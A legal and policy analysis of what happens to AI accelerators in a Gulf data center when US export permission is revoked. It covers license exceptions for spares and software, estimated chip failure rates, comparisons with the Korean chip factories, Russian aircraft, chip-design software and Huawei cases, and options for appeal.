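| Need | Controlled export? | Usual exception | After revocation alone | After an Entity List entry | After a denial order |
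|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement accelerator | Yes | RPL | Exception probably still available | License needed | Forbidden |
| Switches, cables, power supplies | Often no license needed | RPL where one is | Usually still available | License needed | Forbidden |
| Drivers and firmware | Depends on classification | TSU | Exception probably still available | License needed | Forbidden |
| Bug fixes and security patches | Depends on classification | TSU, same consignee only | Exception probably still available | License needed | Forbidden |
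| New software key | Yes, classified like the chip | None specific to keys | New license needed where the chip needs one | License needed | Forbidden |
| Engineer's visit without parts or controlled technology | No | None needed | Allowed | Allowed | Often forbidden |
| Online management system | Usually not | None needed | Allowed | Usually allowed | May count as forbidden servicing |

### Replacement parts

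eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets a supplier send one-for-one replacements for parts in equipment that arrived lawfully. The part must be for an immediate repair and must not improve the machine. The operator must destroy the broken part or return it promptly. Only the original exporter, or someone who has confirmed that the original shipment was authorized, may send the replacement.

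Fewer license exceptions are available for AI chips than for most goods, but RPL, which covers servicing and replacement parts, is one of them. As of July 2026, eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* allows its use for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so a vendor can use it for Saudi Arabia. RPL probably remains available after BIS revokes a license, because the past export is still lawful. A supplier sending a part from a third country must also ensure that the equipment continues "to be lawfully used", and BIS could argue that revocation ends lawful use. That argument is weak if continued use needs no license, which seems likely.

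License Exception RPL is an unreliable basis for running a data center. The conditions of the original authorization "must not have been violated", so on a literal reading one missed report makes the exception unavailable. The ban on improvements also becomes a problem as the chips age, because if the vendor stops making a chip and offers only a faster successor, the operator can't get the successor as a spare part.

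Larger items are harder to replace. A single accelerator module looks like a replacement part, but the exception for parts excludes "major subsystems", which might include a board carrying eight modules. A separate paragraph of RPL covers replacing whole pieces of defective equipment, such as servers, but only if the original shipment had a license or other authorization from BIS. It doesn't cover equipment that has worn out from normal use.

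The operator also cannot use RPL to build up a stockpile. Suppliers may replenish spares that were authorized to accompany the original shipment, but they may not send other parts "to be held abroad as spares for future use". A Saudi operator should therefore ask for spares in the original license application. An approved entity in the UAE can simply order extra chips while it needs no license.

BIS has several ways to close these exceptions without touching the installed chips:

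- It can write into the original license that any replacement will need its own license.
- It can suspend or revoke a license exception without notice, in whole or in part.
- It can put the operator on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS has been unable to check properly. No license exception is then available for a transaction with that operator.

An Entity List entry or a denial order goes further because it works through general prohibitions that license exceptions do not overcome. Under § 740.1 in BIS's *Part 740*, those exceptions overcome only General Prohibitions One, Two, Three and Eight.

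The same reasoning applies to operators that serve Chinese companies. Because § 744.24 is an end-use control, a vendor probably needs a license to supply even one replacement accelerator if it knows the chip is going to a data center above the section's threshold. Unless BIS says otherwise, the "future export restrictions" it threatens could cover spare parts as well as expansion. This is an inference from how the rules fit together.

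### Drivers, fixes and engineers

TSU works similarly for software. eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* allows a supplier to send the minimum software needed to operate lawfully exported equipment, if it is in object code, the form that machines run. It also covers the minimum information needed to install, maintain and repair that equipment, and training limited to that information. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes* confirms that technology for the "use" of a listed item can be controlled, so a repair manual that isn't public may need this exception.

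TSU has stricter terms for bug fixes. The supplier may send them only to the consignee that received the original software, and they may not add to what the software can do. A security patch qualifies, but a new driver that makes the chip faster does not. Vendors often combine the two in one release, so a vendor that wanted to keep supporting a Saudi operator under TSU might have to prepare a separate version with only the fixes. A company that bought the servers second-hand isn't the original consignee and would need another legal basis for receiving fixes.

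The programs that developers use on top of the drivers are less exposed to export controls. Much of this software is open source, and the EAR generally doesn't cover software that anyone may freely download and pass on.

A chip that loses software support can run its old driver indefinitely. The danger is a fault that only the vendor can fix. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a firmware bug that locked storage drives into read-only mode. A bug like this can affect every drive of the same model, unlike random breakdowns, which take out one part at a time.

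A cut-off soon after installation would hurt more than a cut-off two years later, because software for new chips is often immature. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean company Lablup, recounts that engineers training a model on new Nvidia B200 chips ran into failures because a programming tool did not yet support the latest version of Nvidia's software. An operator that lost support at that stage would have to solve such problems alone.

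### How often accelerators fail

Most published failure figures are for interruptions to training jobs, which are far more common than permanent chip failures. A large job usually needs all its chips at once, so a single fault stops the whole job.

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. (Meta's table gives the 148 as 30.1 percent, but it is 35 percent of 419. The counts do add up to 419, so the calculation below uses them.) If every one of those 220 faults had killed a chip, the annual loss would have been:

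(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1%

Newer data from Meta give a lower figure. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 10.5 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused just under a third of these, or about 3.3 a year for every 100 GPUs.

There are reasons not to rely on the lower number alone. Meta credits the improvement partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", and an operator without spares can't set doubtful chips aside as freely. The same engineers estimate one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If the mix of causes stayed the same, that failure rate would bring the rate for GPU faults back to about 9 percent.

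Either rate overstates permanent losses, because many faulty chips recover. Lablup tracked 504 B200s for 55 days and recorded 17 failures, ten of which produced an Nvidia error code. Counting those ten as dead chips would imply an annual loss of 13 percent, but the standard response to each code was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. In a ByteDance cluster described in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), hardware accounted for only 41 percent of fault tickets, software for 46 percent, and the building or its environment for 13 percent.

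*SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes a longer record, covering 19,319 of the Titan supercomputer's GPUs over nearly seven years. Of these, 4,220 (22 percent) had a first serious failure, a rate of at least 3.5 percent a year. Titan's chips were much older, with different work and cooling, so the match with Meta's lower figure may be a coincidence.

### 10,000 accelerators without spares

Suppose a Saudi operator has 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers and receives no replacements. If a fraction *r* fails permanently each year, the number left after *t* years is:

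10,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*

| Assumption | Annual loss | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the GPU faults in Meta's 2026 data are permanent | 1.7% | 9,830 | 9,663 | 9,499 |
| All of them are permanent | 3.3% | 9,670 | 9,351 | 9,042 |
| All GPU and memory faults in Meta's 2024 data are permanent | 9% | 9,100 | 8,281 | 7,536 |
| An accelerator lasts about five years on average | 20% | 8,000 | 6,400 | 5,120 |

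The last row comes from a rougher source, BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), in which people in the industry say that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. They mostly see heavily used chips that have already broken, and a chip that needs repair may still be fixable, so this row is best read as a warning about what age and poor maintenance could do.

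The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, although older chips may fail faster. It also assumes that the rest of each server keeps working, and that staff can move good accelerators out of broken servers.

Moving working chips between servers would roughly double the number of complete servers after three years. If 3.3 percent of chips failed each year, at random, and nobody moved any, only about 45 percent of the eight-chip servers, or about 560, would still have all eight working. By combining the surviving chips, the operator could fill about 1,130. Such swaps need no American permission if the user and use stay the same, but they do need skilled technicians and chip modules that can be removed from the board.

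Other server parts will also need repair or replacement. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM clusters with hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of those failures required vendor repair. If the rates are per server, this operator would have 25 to 60 breakdowns a month. Most would probably involve cheaper parts, some of which it could buy from suppliers outside the EAR. Network links fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a rate of 0.057 percent a month at Alibaba, or about 70 failures a year among 10,000 links.

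Without new spares, the operator can't devote every surviving chip to one training run, because some must be held in reserve to replace those that fail. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimated that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. A failure is less disruptive when the chips are serving users, because many copies of a model can run on separate servers and one failure stops only one copy.

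### Repair without the vendor

Operators can keep advanced chips running for years without Nvidia's help, as they have in China. BNN Bloomberg found about a dozen small companies there repairing banned Nvidia chips in mid-2025. One could fix up to 500 chips a month, for $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room that could hold 256 servers. Some of the A100s and H100s in the country had been running around the clock for years.

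At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, about 900 of the Saudi operator's chips would fail in the first year. A shop of that size could work through them in two months, though some would be beyond repair. Nvidia calls using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The number of paying customers is evidence against that claim, but it isn't a measure of how well the repaired chips perform.

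A Gulf operator couldn't send its chips to Shenzhen for repair without a license, because that would be a reexport to China, which is in Country Group D:5. It would have to train its own repair staff or hire someone locally. Replacement memory could be the bottleneck, since the most advanced kind is also export-controlled.

### Falling behind newer chips

An old cluster can work perfectly and still become uncompetitive. The GB300 is roughly eight times as fast as the A100, which came out about five years earlier, so speed improved by about 50 percent a year. If that pace continues, a rival that buys 10,000 new accelerators three years from now will have about 3.5 times the computing power of the Saudi cluster on the day BIS cut it off.

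The Saudi operator would then have 29 percent of its rival's computing power with no failures and 26 percent with the 3.3 percent failure rate. Nearly all of the relative decline comes from being unable to buy new chips rather than from the lack of spare parts.

How long the chips stay useful depends on the work. A company trying to train the strongest models would have serious difficulty competing within two or three years, partly because it would pay much more for electricity per calculation than its rivals. A hospital system running an established model might hardly be affected. Better models can also make old chips more useful, as long as the new software still runs on the old drivers.

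### A crisis of weeks or a dispute of years

Withdrawing support would change almost nothing in an eight-week crisis. Out of 10,000 accelerators, the operator would lose about 50 at the 3.3 percent rate or 140 at the 9 percent rate. Ordinary spares would cover that. Lablup's cluster, for example, kept three of its 63 servers as spares, or nearly 5 percent.

The exceptions are services that can stop on a fixed date or at once. If a software key expires in week three, or if a company in California runs the system that assigns jobs to servers, the operator could lose much of its capacity even though every chip still works. An operator can reduce this risk before any dispute by choosing keys that don't expire and running the management system itself. BIS would put more short-term pressure on the operator through one such dependency than through a ban on spare parts.

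But if a dispute lasted three years, the shortages of parts, fixes and new chips would make one another worse, and the operator would increasingly have to choose between running a smaller, older cluster and settling with the US government. This pressure would build slowly, so an operator that wanted to finish one important training run would still have plenty of time.

### Can anyone locate or disable the chips remotely?

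Nvidia denies that its chips contain any hidden means of disabling them. In 2025, after China's internet regulator summoned the company over its H20 chip, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* identifies the writer as the chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure buyers. But its position still allows optional software that the customer controls, and it doesn't promise anyone future keys or updates.

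Nvidia has also developed optional software that customers can install to monitor their chips and check where they are. An operator in a dispute with BIS could presumably remove it.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometers from the server. The chip also has to prove its identity, or another machine could reply in its place.

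The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

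As of December 5, 2026, the act is not law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a July move to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill and that congressional leaders could release its text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill.

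The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose its monitoring requirement. Commerce could choose periodic audits instead of electronic tracking, but Rehman objects that audits on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to move chips. The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a country, so it seems to exclude chips that stay where they are. Its stated purpose is to detect illegal diversion, and the quoted text does not require a shutdown function.

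No BIS rule in force appears to require AI chips to have a location check or a remote off switch. The Federal Register text of the July rule for the UAE includes neither requirement. An individual license could require either, but a location check would be of little use to BIS after an ordinary revocation, when it already knows where the chips are and wants them turned off.

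## What happened when permission was withdrawn after delivery in earlier cases?

In four recent cases, the United States cut off supplies or support to companies that already had American technology, and most of the installed equipment kept running. BIS treated continued use as unlawful only in the case of Western aircraft in Russia, where most of the fleet kept flying anyway. It relied on new flights and on orders against the airlines, not on the original deliveries.

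None of the documents and reports cited here records BIS revoking a license for AI chips that were already installed.

### The Korean memory factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory chip makers, have factories in China that depend on American tools. BIS restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 but gave SK Hynix a year's permission to keep supplying its plants. In October 2023, BIS made the company a validated end user, so suppliers no longer needed a license for each sale, according to SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing with American securities regulators.

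BIS announced the end of this arrangement on August 29, 2025. The operative part of *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) only deletes three names from a list: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary, and a factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had agreed to buy from Intel. The change took effect on December 31. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had been told its Nanjing plant would lose the same status that day.

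The rule contains no instructions about tools already in the factories. BIS gave the companies 120 days to get licenses, according to its announcement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). The agency said it intended to grant licenses letting them "operate their existing fabs", but not licenses to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

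BIS probably used that phrase to refer to the parts and tools that a working factory has to keep buying. Although the phrase alone might suggest that a company needs a license to run a factory, the status that BIS withdrew covered only exports, reexports and in-country transfers to the factories.

BIS then introduced annual approvals. SK Hynix has to submit a plan of the American equipment it expects to need, and in December 2025 BIS gave it a license for 2026. *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (The Star, 2025) reports that Samsung got one too. *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025) reports TSMC's statement that its own annual license ensured "uninterrupted fab operations". BIS had expected the revocation to add 1,000 license applications a year, and the annual licenses presumably avoid many of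 them.

The ban on expansion has had more effect than the revocation. The annual licenses limit quantities, and SK Hynix wants more American tools to fill an empty cleanroom in Dalian. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company describes this as using space it already has, while Washington sees a possible expansion or upgrade. According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, held to the ban on expansion at a late October meeting, although Commerce had not formally denied a license.

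SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to invest about $45 billion in two factories in New York on condition that Washington approved the tools for Dalian. On December 4, 2026, The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm had dropped the plan and that Commerce still had not granted the licenses. One source also blamed a slowdown in the market for flash memory. BIS kept its position, and the United States may have lost a large investment as a result.

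In early November, the company and Commerce were still negotiating a separate license for the equipment needed to maintain Dalian in 2027. An annual license lets BIS bargain again each year without revoking anything.

It also gives the companies a reason to hurry, as the April expiry date does for G42. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both were spending more on equipment for their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027 and upgrading existing lines, even as access to Western tools became less predictable.

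### Western aircraft in Russia

The Russian case is the closest BIS has come to trying to stop the use of equipment already abroad. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying hundreds of Boeing and Airbus planes, many owned by Western leasing companies.

BIS's September 2025 *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* against Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, describes two steps BIS took in 2022. On February 24, it began requiring a license for aircraft and aircraft parts going to Russia and adopted a policy of denying applications. On March 2, it withdrew a license exception for planes that Russians owned, leased, chartered or controlled. After that, such a plane needed a license to fly into Russia if it was American-made or if more than 25 percent of its value was controlled American content.

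Each flight into Russia from another country was a new reexport, so an airline could violate the EAR with a plane it had received lawfully years before. BIS lacks this basis for enforcement against installed servers because they stay in place.

On March 18, 2022, BIS's *Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation* listed planes that had flown to Russia since March 2 in apparent violation of US export rules. BIS warned that General Prohibition Ten, the ban on dealing with items tied to a known violation, applied to these planes. Anyone anywhere, including in Russia, risked prosecution for servicing a listed plane without permission. BIS said this "effectively grounded" the planes for international flights.

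BIS's list of aircraft exported to Russia in apparent violation of US export controls began with nearly 100 American-made planes, according to Aviation News Online's *BIS identifies first foreign-produced commercial aircraft exported to Russia*. On March 30, BIS added 73 more and removed 12 that it had authorized to return to their owners, according to its *Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022). In August it added the first 25 foreign-made planes, because of their American content.

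BIS listed the planes because of their flights, not merely because they were in Russia when the rules changed. This supports the view that a new license requirement does not by itself make it unlawful to use goods that have already arrived, though BIS said the list was incomplete.

The warning covered refueling as well as repairs, so BIS might argue that supplying electricity to smuggled chips in a data center is like refueling a plane. That argument would depend on General Prohibition Ten, because the definition of servicing in BIS's standard denial order is narrower.

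### The orders against the airlines

BIS issued a temporary denial order against Aeroflot on April 7, 2022, and has renewed it repeatedly. PolicyRisk's *US Slaps Ongoing Export Ban on Sanctioned Russian URAL Airlines* lists another renewal in 2026. BIS has also renewed its orders against other airlines, including S7's for a fifth time in December 2025 (Akin Gump, *New Updates for 09-Dec-2025*, 2025) and Aviastar-TU's in March 2026 (BIS, *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges*, 2026).

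The standard wording of a denial order leaves open whether the target may run equipment it already has. BIS found that Aeroflot had violated its denial order by operating planes on flights "both into and within Russia". A domestic flight involves no reexport, so BIS evidently thinks a denial order can forbid operation itself.

This finding is evidence of BIS's view, not a court ruling. Nobody opposed the 2025 renewal, so BIS did not have to answer the argument that the order restricts transactions but not use. The planes BIS named were US-made Boeings, so the finding is less useful in a case about servers that went straight from Taiwan to the Gulf.

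The orders achieved little, as the flights BIS cited in the same order show. Four planes made 24 flights between July 25 and September 1, 2025, and 18 of them were international, to or from Belarus, Egypt, the Maldives, Thailand and Turkey. BIS had based the original order partly on a flight by one of these planes, a Boeing 777, from Dubai to Moscow on March 6, 2022. More than three years later, that plane was still carrying passengers to Antalya. Airports abroad had evidently kept handling these planes despite BIS's warning.

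### How many planes kept flying

In June 2026, more than four years after the restrictions began, about 81 percent of the planes at 11 Russian airlines were still in service. The newspaper Kommersant counted 130 of the 673 planes as not flying, according to HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). These airlines carry more than 90 percent of the country's passengers.

If sanctions caused all 130 groundings, the airlines lost about 5 percent of their fleet a year, which is within the range of estimates for AI chips without spare parts. The comparison is rough because the count doesn't separate Western planes from Russian ones, and every airline has some planes in maintenance.

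The airlines had sources of parts and maintenance that the chip estimates do not assume. They took parts from grounded planes and bought others through intermediaries in third countries. In 2023, Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for maintenance by Mahan Air, which was also under a denial order. *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025) found that Russia had persistent trouble getting electronics and machine tools but still kept its aircraft flying. The study is mainly about the air force but includes some evidence on civilian airlines.

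The strain on Russian airlines has grown. In June, The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reported that several airlines had unusually many grounded planes. By October, Russia was asking Vietnam for planes, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). The embargo on parts seems to have worked slowly, and it has not stopped the airlines from flying.

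Most foreign companies that had leased planes to Russian airlines could not get them back. In March 2022, Russia changed its law so that airlines could register leased foreign planes in Russia and keep using them. The owners' contracts entitled them to the planes, but the planes were in Russia and the Russian government backed the airlines. An American company that leases servers to a foreign operator would face the same problem if the host government backed the operator.

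### Chip-design software for China

In late May 2025, BIS restricted the supply of chip-design software to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a processor before a factory makes it. BIS sent letters telling Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market, that they needed a license to supply the software and related technology when a party to the transaction was in China. Most such sales had not needed a license before.

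Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders. BIS withdrew the requirement on July 2, as Washington and Beijing carried out a trade deal that also covered Chinese rare earth exports. The companies then began to restore access.

The letters covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers. They did not require Chinese engineers to delete the programs or stop using them. A copy on a customer's own computers could keep working until its key expired, but the supplier would have needed a license to send a new key. Customers could lose technical support and online services immediately.

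The restrictions lasted about 40 days, which is too short to show what would have happened as more keys expired. They still had some effect after they ended. In September, Synopsys said that they had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China, though the company also had other problems in the same part of its business.

Of the four cases, this one most resembles the situation of a data center whose operator depends on software keys or on a management system in California. BIS caused trouble within days just by telling three suppliers to stop, without needing to control the customer's computers.

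### Huawei

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 but later licensed some sales to it. In May 2024, BIS revoked licenses that had let Intel supply processors for Huawei's laptops and Qualcomm supply chips for its phones. By early July, BIS had revoked eight Huawei licenses that year, according to a Commerce Department document prepared for Congress.

Revoking Intel's and Qualcomm's licenses to sell chips to Huawei stopped further sales. Neither company reported any duty to recover chips that Huawei already had, or to stop Huawei from using them. The licenses are confidential, so they may have contained undisclosed conditions. But recovering chips from laptops and phones that Huawei had already sold would have been nearly impossible.

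Huawei responded by replacing the American parts. Qualcomm had already expected its chip sales to Huawei to end, because Huawei had started using its own processors in new phones. In May 2025, Huawei introduced laptops with its own processor and operating system. The revocations may have hurt Huawei in the short run, but also removed one of its reasons to keep buying American chips.

In 2019, BIS issued a temporary general license that let suppliers support Huawei networks and phones already in use. Phone companies in the United States and elsewhere ran networks on Huawei equipment, and maintaining them sometimes required sending American software or technical information to Huawei. BIS extended the license several times and let it expire in August 2020.

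That license authorized exports to Huawei. No one needed it to keep running a network, and its expiry did not make the networks unlawful. This modestly supports the view that, under the EAR, exporting items for an installed machine may require permission even when running the machine does not.

### The cases compared

| Case | Dependence on outside support | Who owned the equipment | Host government's attitude | Duration |
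|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung and SK Hynix factories | High: a steady supply of parts and tools | The Korean companies | China opposed the revocation | Since December 31, 2025, with annual licenses |
| Aircraft in Russia | High: parts, inspections and repairs | Often Western leasing companies | Russia helped airlines keep the planes | Since February 2022 |
| Chip-design software | High for keys, fixes and support | Suppliers owned the programs; customers ran copies | China opposed the restriction and was negotiating with Washington | About 40 days |
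| Huawei | Low for delivered chips, higher for new products | Huawei and its customers | China supported Huawei | Since May 2024 |
| Gulf AI data center | Low for a few months, higher over several years | The operator or an American cloud company | Friendly to Washington, but invested in the project | No known case |

China's commerce ministry criticized the loss of the Korean factories' status as harmful to the global chip supply chain, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*. But China could not supply the American tools the factories needed, so the companies still had to negotiate with BIS. In Russia, the host government's support mattered more because it let the airlines keep planes that their owners wanted back.

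### What a Gulf data center has in common with them

A Gulf operator that is still expanding is most like the Korean companies. Both want a long series of deliveries from American suppliers, and both have governments that depend on good relations with Washington, so the operator will probably negotiate. BIS's treatment of the Korean factories suggests that it might let the operator maintain what it already has but not expand.

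An annual maintenance license would give BIS less power over a finished data center than over a chip factory. A factory needs new parts constantly, while a data center can run for months on the spares in its storeroom.

A Gulf operator also lacks some of the weaknesses of a Russian airline:

- **Its equipment stays put.** A server never lands in a third country that might seize it, as Argentina did with the Emtrasur 747.
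- **It can tolerate broken parts.** An airline has to ground a plane with a serious fault. A data center can switch off the bad server and keep using the others.
- **Outsiders can see less.** BIS used public flight-tracking data as evidence against Aeroflot. There is no public record of which customer is using a particular server in Riyadh.

Russia's airlines had little to lose by defying US export controls, because BIS had already adopted a policy of denying them new planes and parts. But Gulf operators such as Humain and G42 still want American chips. The Russian case is therefore a better guide to how long equipment can last under an embargo than to whether a Gulf operator would defy one.

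In the longer term, operators may respond as Huawei did. An operator that expects more revocations has a reason to buy its next chips from another supplier, even if those chips are worse.

A restriction can end for reasons unrelated to the companies it affects, as happened in the design-software case. A Gulf government might similarly try to offer investment or military cooperation to get a license back, though SK Hynix's $45 billion plan did not change BIS's decision about Dalian.

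### The cases nobody hears about

These four cases became public partly because companies listed on American stock markets have to disclose events that could seriously affect their business. Intel, Qualcomm, Cadence and Synopsys therefore had reason to report what BIS had told them. BIS also publishes its rules and denial orders. But Humain belongs to a sovereign wealth fund and G42 is privately held, so a phone call from US officials to either company might never appear in a public document.

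A count of public cases could make BIS look weaker than it is, because its most effective threats tend not to become public. Suppose BIS privately warned a Gulf operator that it would hold up the next 10,000 chips unless the operator dropped a Chinese customer. If the operator agreed the same afternoon, there would be no revocation, Entity List entry or court case to count.

Failed private threats could also be missing from the record. BIS might make a private threat, be refused, and decide that a public fight was not worth the trouble. The four cases show what BIS has done openly and what happened to the equipment afterward, but not how often private pressure succeeds.

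A revoked AI chip license would also be hard to find, because licenses are confidential and a vendor might not have to disclose a revocation that was small compared with its total sales. The lack of a public example is reasonable evidence that BIS has not revoked a very large license after the chips were installed, but much weaker evidence that it has not revoked a small one.

The nearest public example is the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under earlier export limits. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 there. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It reported no duty to recover or disable the chips it had delivered. This was a new license requirement, not a revocation, but it had the same practical result for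 buyers, who kept the chips they had and could not get more unless the US government licensed the sale.

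## Can a licensee or operator contest a revocation or claim compensation?

A company can ask BIS to reverse a revocation but would probably lose in court, because ECRA exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review. Courts have refused to compensate companies for trade permits the government withdrew. An owner ordered to destroy or surrender chips it had paid for would have a better claim to compensation, especially if the owner were American.

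### Asking for reasons

The cheapest first step is to ask BIS why it revoked the license and what would persuade it to grant another, though BIS doesn't have to answer. A company has more rights when BIS plans to refuse a new application. Under § 750.6, BIS must then tell the applicant the legal basis for the refusal, any changes that would make it reconsider and, as far as national security allows, its specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond.

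A vendor can use this procedure after a revocation by applying for a new license for its undelivered chips. If BIS intends to refuse, it has to give its reasons, which will probably resemble those for the revocation. The procedure doesn't help an operator whose chips have all arrived, because there is no shipment left to license.

### A formal appeal

Part 756 of the EAR (*Appeals and Judicial Review*) allows "any person directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. That wording covers a foreign operator as well as the vendor that held the license. BIS must receive the appeal within 45 days of the date on its written notice. An operator may hear about the revocation only from its vendor, so its supply contract should require the vendor to forward any notice immediately.

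The Under Secretary can refuse a hearing and has no fixed deadline for deciding an appeal, but must give a written decision with reasons. That decision is final. The revocation stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to pause it, so a vendor with 3,000 chips in a warehouse can't ship them while it waits for a decision.

Several of the measures that BIS could use against an operator fall outside this procedure:

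| BIS's action | Can the company appeal under Part 756? |
|---|---|
| Revoking a license | Probably |
| Refusing a new license | Yes |
| Removing a company from the UAE's approved list | No, because this changes a regulation |
| Adopting a rule such as § 744.24 | No, though anyone may ask BIS to change a rule |
| Refusing to take a company off the Entity List | No |
| Issuing a temporary denial order | No; Part 766 has its own procedure |
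| Denying export privileges after a criminal conviction | Yes |

A revocation under § 750.8 can probably be appealed, because that section is in Part 750. But BIS could argue that no revocation can be appealed, because Part 756 excludes "other actions under parts 764 and 766" and § 764.6 lists revocation among BIS's protective measures.

### Getting off the Entity List

A listed operator can ask the interagency End-User Review Committee to remove it from the list. Removal requires a unanimous vote. Moloney (2025), in a law review comment, criticizes the listing system for long delays, a lack of transparency and limited judicial review. Moloney recommends that the committee give listed companies a factual justification and publish a more realistic timetable for removals. An operator that doesn't know the facts behind its listing has to guess which ones to dispute.

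### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, lacks evidence or misreads the law. But § 4821(a), in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts "functions exercised" under ECRA, including those of BIS, from that act's judicial review provisions, with two exceptions that don't cover an ordinary revocation. The 1979 export control statute contained nearly the same exemption.

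A company can still claim that BIS exceeded its powers under ECRA (an ultra vires claim) or violated the Constitution. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that constitutional claims survive under the Supreme Court's decision in *Webster v. Doe* because ECRA doesn't exclude them.

A company on BIS's Entity List normally can't get a court to consider whether BIS had enough evidence and explained itself adequately. The federal appeals court in Washington did consider those questions about the Defense Department in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), where the drone maker DJI challenged its place on the department's list of Chinese military companies, which rests on a different statute. The court upheld part of the lower court's ruling against DJI and reversed part.

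Even when a court hears a case against BIS, the company may not see all the evidence, because Section 756.3 allows the government to show classified information to the judge alone.

### The Esquel case

The main precedent is a lawsuit by Changji Esquel, a textile company that runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In July 2020, BIS added the company to the Entity List for using forced labor. Changji Esquel denied this and asked BIS for relief. It then sued, along with its parent company, and asked the court to suspend the listing while the case continued.

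Esquel mainly argued that ECRA didn't allow BIS to list a company for human rights abuses. The statute requires the Commerce Department to list foreign persons who threaten the United States under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure, but it mentions human rights in a separate paragraph.

The appeals court rejected this in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Judge Katsas wrote that a company making an ultra vires claim must show, among other things, that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. ECRA does not prohibit listing companies over human rights. Its catch-all provision, § 4813(a)(16), also allows any other action that is necessary to carry out the statute and not otherwise prohibited by law. The court added that it owes the government extra deference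 on foreign policy and national security.

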